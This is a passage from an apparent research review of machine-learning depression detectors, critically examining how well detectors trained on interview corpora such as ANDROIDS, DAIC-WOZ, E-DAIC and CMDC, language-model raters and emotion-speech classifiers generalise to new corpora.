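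In *Multimodal Domain Generalization for Depression Detection*, Tabaraei, Simonetta and Ntalampiras (2026) applied this method to the sound and transcripts of the ANDROIDS interviews. Accuracy rose from 90.7% to 93.2%, which means about three more of the 116 participants were classified correctly. The gain was not statistically significant in their own test. They also chose the inputs and the clip length from 36 combinations, apparently by their scores on the same test folds.

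Tabaraei and colleagues use "domain" in their title to mean a single speaker. All their training and test data came from ANDROIDS, which they acknowledge as a limitation, so whether the detector works on another corpus is unknown. No speaker appeared in both the training and test data, and they used only the participants' turns, so the score doesn't come from speaker leakage or the interviewer's words. An earlier attempt to hide speaker identity, on DAIC-WOZ, had mixed results even on new speakers from the same corpus.

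Training a model to hide the speaker's identity would not reliably remove the shortcuts that matter for transfer. Each ANDROIDS speaker has one label, so any cue that reveals the label also helps the speaker discriminator rule out about half of the speakers. This is as true of a hum in the patients' consultation rooms as of a flat voice caused by depression. Gradient reversal pushes the model to discard both cues while the depression error pushes it to keep them, and nothing in the method separates one cue from the other.

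Treating whole corpora as domains addresses the problem more directly, but it conflicts with detecting depression when prevalence differs between corpora. In the five corpora that Polak and colleagues pooled, ANDROIDS supplied 58 of the 150 depressed speakers (39%) and 54 of the 440 others (12%). A vector that reveals depression therefore also contains some information about the corpus, and an encoder can't remove all of that information without losing some about depression. Equalising prevalence across the corpora beforehand would avoid this conflict.

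Some researchers also train the detector on unlabelled recordings from the target corpus, which is called domain adaptation. This may help a clinic that has many recordings but few diagnoses. But because the detector has trained on recordings from the target corpus, its score on that corpus doesn't predict how well it would do on a third one.

### Training on several corpora

In *Towards Stable Cross-Domain Depression Recognition under Missing Modalities*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on five corpora together: CMDC, EATD, DAIC-WOZ, the German AVEC 2014 recordings and the YouTube diaries of D-Vlog. They translated the Chinese and German transcripts into English and added sound and video where available. They say the resulting model, SCD-MLLM, has "superior cross-domain generalization".

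However, the model was trained on part of each corpus and tested on another part of the same corpus. The results show that one model can handle five corpora it was trained on, but not whether it would work on a sixth.

The prompts may even make depression harder to detect in a new corpus. The EATD prompt describes answers to a questionnaire, and the D-Vlog prompt describes a self-narrated video. Because each description occurs with only one corpus in training, the model can learn a separate rule for each corpus, and it would have no such rule for a new one.

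Pooling helped on some of the known corpora. On EATD, using text and audio, macro-F1 rose from 0.649 for a model trained on that corpus alone to 0.749 for the pooled model. On D-Vlog, using all inputs, the score fell slightly, from 0.984 to 0.974. Small differences mean little here, because the paper gives the pooled model's text-only score on EATD as 0.608 in one comparison and 0.643 in another. The model's outputs are partly random, which may explain the discrepancy.

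SCD-MLLM classified everyone in the CMDC test set correctly. That set evidently had 18 people, since two rival designs scored 0.944 and 0.889 on it, which correspond to 17 and 16 correct answers out of 18. With so few people, even a perfect score leaves a 95% interval for the true accuracy that extends down to about 0.81.

A proper test would leave out each of the five corpora in turn, train on the other four and report the score on the one left out. When Polak and colleagues did this with simpler speech classifiers, none did better than chance.

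### Larger collections

Most public corpora have fewer than 300 participants, so more data is an obvious remedy. *Robust Speech and Natural Language Processing Models for Depression Screening* (Lu, Harati and colleagues, 2024) used about 16,000 sessions from 11,000 people. Ellipsis Health had collected the sessions, which averaged four to five minutes, with spoken prompts and a PHQ-8 form, as in Rutowski and colleagues' study. The roughly 3,080 test sessions each came from a different person, and none of these people appeared in the training data.

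The abstract gives an AUROC of at least 0.80 for both models, but the detailed results give 0.825 for the text model and 0.779 for the acoustic one. Lu and colleagues add that combining several models of the same type gains another two to three points. With this many people, each figure is accurate to within about two points.

These scores are well below 0.95, but they are much better evidence that the detector picks up real signs of depression. The company did not recruit patients and controls separately, so it had no reason to record them in different rooms. People used their own devices, and no interviewer chose follow-up questions based on their answers.

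The subgroup results strengthen the case. People who used the app late at night were depressed more often (31%) than those who used it in the afternoon (23%), so the time of day could have been a shortcut. Yet the acoustic model's AUROC was 0.758 among late-night sessions alone and 0.776 among afternoon sessions, where the time of day can't help much. It was also similar for men (0.769) and women (0.774). The clearest weakness was among Hispanic speakers, for whom the acoustic model's AUROC fell to 0.676, compared with 0.788 for the text model.

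Lu and colleagues all worked for Ellipsis Health, which develops the models and owns the data. More importantly, all the recordings came from the company's app. A text model could therefore depend on the app's prompts, and both models were tuned to people willing to use the app. Lu and colleagues describe their test data as subsets of "a matched collection" and leave tests on other corpora to future work.

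An even larger speech model could be tested this way. Chen and Peng (2026) report in *HiMA-MDD* that the company Kintsugi Health trained and evaluated its model on about 863 hours of speech from 35,000 people, and E-DAIC is not among the model's listed sources. They use the model's estimates as extra evidence in their own system. Scoring those estimates alone against the E-DAIC labels would show how well a model trained on a large speech collection transfers to another corpus.

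### Language models as raters

Another approach is to build the symptoms of depression into the model instead of training it to learn from a corpus how depressed people talk. In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues built classifiers that had to base their decisions on PHQ-9 symptoms in Reddit posts. These transferred better between Reddit datasets than an ordinary language model classifier did, but the study used only Reddit text, not interviews.

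Newer language models can rate a transcript without any training on depression labels. Ishikawa and Duke tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on E-DAIC. They asked it to act as an expert in psychiatric diagnosis, estimate each PHQ-8 item and give a probability of depression. Its AUROC was 0.825 (interval about 0.77 to 0.88), compared with 0.647 (interval 0.57 to 0.72) for the text model they trained on E-DAIC.

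This ranking did not use the E-DAIC labels, so the untrained model passes the test for ranking but not for detection, because Ishikawa and Duke needed the labels to find the threshold of about 0.15. At that threshold, the model correctly flagged 58 of the 86 depressed participants and wrongly flagged 51 of the 189 others. A clinic without labelled patients could not know that 0.15 works better than 0.5. Ishikawa and Duke also can't rule out that the model's original training data included E-DAIC, although restricted access to the corpus makes this unlikely.

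*Dep-LLM* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the rating into steps. A language model extracts what the participant said about family, work, mental state and medical history, then writes an overall summary. For each of the four topics and the summary, it estimates how strongly the evidence points to depression, to health or to neither, and gives a reason. Estimates count for more when the model's word predictions were more certain, meaning they had lower entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. The method classifies the participant as depressed if the total evidence for depression is at least as strong as the evidence for health.

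Lyu and colleagues tried this with 21 open models on DAIC-WOZ. The best, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, had a macro-F1 of 0.818 on the 47 test participants, compared with 0.685 when they just asked it for a decision. On E-DAIC's 56 test participants, the figures were 0.733 and 0.596. They present the second result as evidence of generalisability. It shows that the gain holds for new people, but both corpora use the same virtual interviewer and questionnaire.

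They also tested commercial models without the extra steps. The E-DAIC test set counts below are the only whole numbers that fit the published accuracies and F1 scores.

| Model | Depressed people found, of 17 | False alarms, of 39 | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 14 | 0.79 | 0.725 |
| Dep-LLM with Gemma 3 | 14 | 11 | 0.77 | 0.733 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 14 | 0.76 | 0.705 |
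| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 13 | 0.72 | 0.679 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 12 | 11 | 0.71 | 0.689 |
| Grok 4.3 | 12 | 15 | 0.66 | 0.626 |

Without any training on the corpus, Gemini found all but one of the depressed participants. Dep-LLM led on macro-F1 but not on balanced accuracy, and with 17 depressed people neither lead means much. All six systems flagged more than a quarter of the people who were not depressed. By contrast, the probabilities from gpt-oss-120b were too low for a threshold of 0.5. So the right threshold seems to depend on the model and the prompt as well as the corpus.

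*HiMA-MDD* divides the work further. One agent (a language model with a set task) matches each question and answer to PHQ-8 items, four specialists score the items, and another agent checks the result and can trigger one revision. The total score then decides the label. The complete system also calibrates the agents' scores with a regression for each item. Chen and Peng fitted these regressions on the training and development participants of E-DAIC and reported results on its test participants. They also tested on DAIC-WOZ, which belongs to the same family, so neither test involves an unrelated corpus.

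For comparison, Chen and colleagues' paper on SCD-MLLM includes a wider test of models without fine-tuning. They gave the same transcripts to two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. The scores below are for text alone and appear to be macro-F1.

| Corpus | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 | SCD-MLLM, trained on all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMDC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| D-Vlog | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| EATD | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
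| DAIC-WOZ | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| AVEC 2014 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.47 |

Two general-purpose models correctly classified everyone in the CMDC test set from translated transcripts, whereas Xia's detector needed training to reach 0.95 on the same corpus. The test set is small, but the result supports the view that the patients and controls in CMDC are unusually easy to tell apart from what they say.

On AVEC's German recordings, both models did worse than chance. The results across the table are consistent with the models relying on talk about symptoms. CMDC consists of clinical interviews, and many D-Vlog speakers talk about living with depression, whereas the AVEC recordings are free-form speech that may hardly mention symptoms. Fine-tuning on all five corpora beat both untrained models only on DAIC-WOZ and AVEC, and the AVEC score was still below 0.5.

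### Learning from emotional speech

A rater that relies on what people say is little help if they don't talk about their symptoms. *SpeechDx* provides the most promising evidence for using the voice instead. It tested classifiers on datasets they weren't trained on, and for several pairs of related conditions, the best one came close to matching classifiers trained on the target dataset. For example, a classifier trained to detect Alzheimer's disease had an AUROC of 0.94 on aphasia, a language disorder often caused by stroke, compared with 0.97 for the best one trained on aphasia.

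E-DAIC is the benchmark's only depression corpus, so the benchmark does not test transfer from one depression corpus to another. In the relevant pairs, classifiers learned to separate negative emotions from others using emotional speech from RAVDESS or IEMOCAP, then ranked the E-DAIC participants by the same score.

| Encoder | AUROC on depression, from two emotion datasets |
|---|---|
| emotion2vec+ | 0.74 and 0.75 |
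| The other 11 encoders | 0.38 to 0.58 |

The good results come from one encoder, but selecting it by its E-DAIC score can't explain them. The interval for 0.75 is 0.68 to 0.81, and the encoder ranked first with both datasets. It was also the natural choice in advance, because its developers pretrained it on about 160,000 hours of emotional speech.

Results from the other encoders show that this can't be expected of every speech model. With one of the emotion datasets, six of the twelve encoders ranked depressed participants significantly lower than the others, so people whose voices the classifier rated as more negative were less likely to be depressed. Without labels, a clinic could not tell whether its ranking was reversed.

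Comparing the 0.75 from transfer with the 0.65 from training on depression itself somewhat overstates the benefit of transfer. The 0.75 comes from all 275 participants, while the 0.65 comes from the 56 in the official test set and has an interval from 0.47 to 0.82. The emotion datasets also provided far more training examples, 4,246 compared with 163 according to the paper. Still, a classifier trained without any depression labels distinguished depressed people from others well above chance.

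### The case for optimism

Unlike detectors trained on a depression corpus, Gemini, gpt-oss-120b and the emotion classifier can't have learned which room, question or recruitment site goes with the depression label in one project. An AUROC of 0.75 or 0.83 from such a model is therefore stronger evidence of a real connection with depression than 0.98 from cross-validation on 78 people.

The symptom-summary model trained on DAIC interviews also scored near the ceiling on CMDC, although the language, interviewer and labelling method were different. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 did equally well on CMDC with no depression training. These results show that a text model can transfer between corpora when both contain detailed accounts of symptoms.

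Three different approaches score similarly when ranking people with the full range of symptoms. The models trained on thousands of app users scored 0.78 and 0.83, the untrained language model scored 0.83, and the classifier trained on emotional speech scored 0.75. These results are not fully independent, because all three approaches used PHQ-8 labels and the last two used the same participants. But their agreement suggests that moderate performance is possible without the shortcuts of a small corpus.

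Some shortcuts can still mislead a model that has never been trained on depression. A language model can also infer a psychiatric history from Ellie's follow-up questions. An emotion classifier may label the speech of sad or tired people as negative even when they are not depressed. Neither kind of model has a threshold known to work in a new setting.

MODMA, PDCH and ANDROIDS would be a demanding test, because Xia's detector failed on all three. Researchers could fix the language model, prompt, emotion classifier and both thresholds in advance, then run the system once on each corpus. In the ANDROIDS reading task, everyone reads the same words, so any success of the emotion classifier would have to come from the voice or the recording. A silence test could help separate the two.
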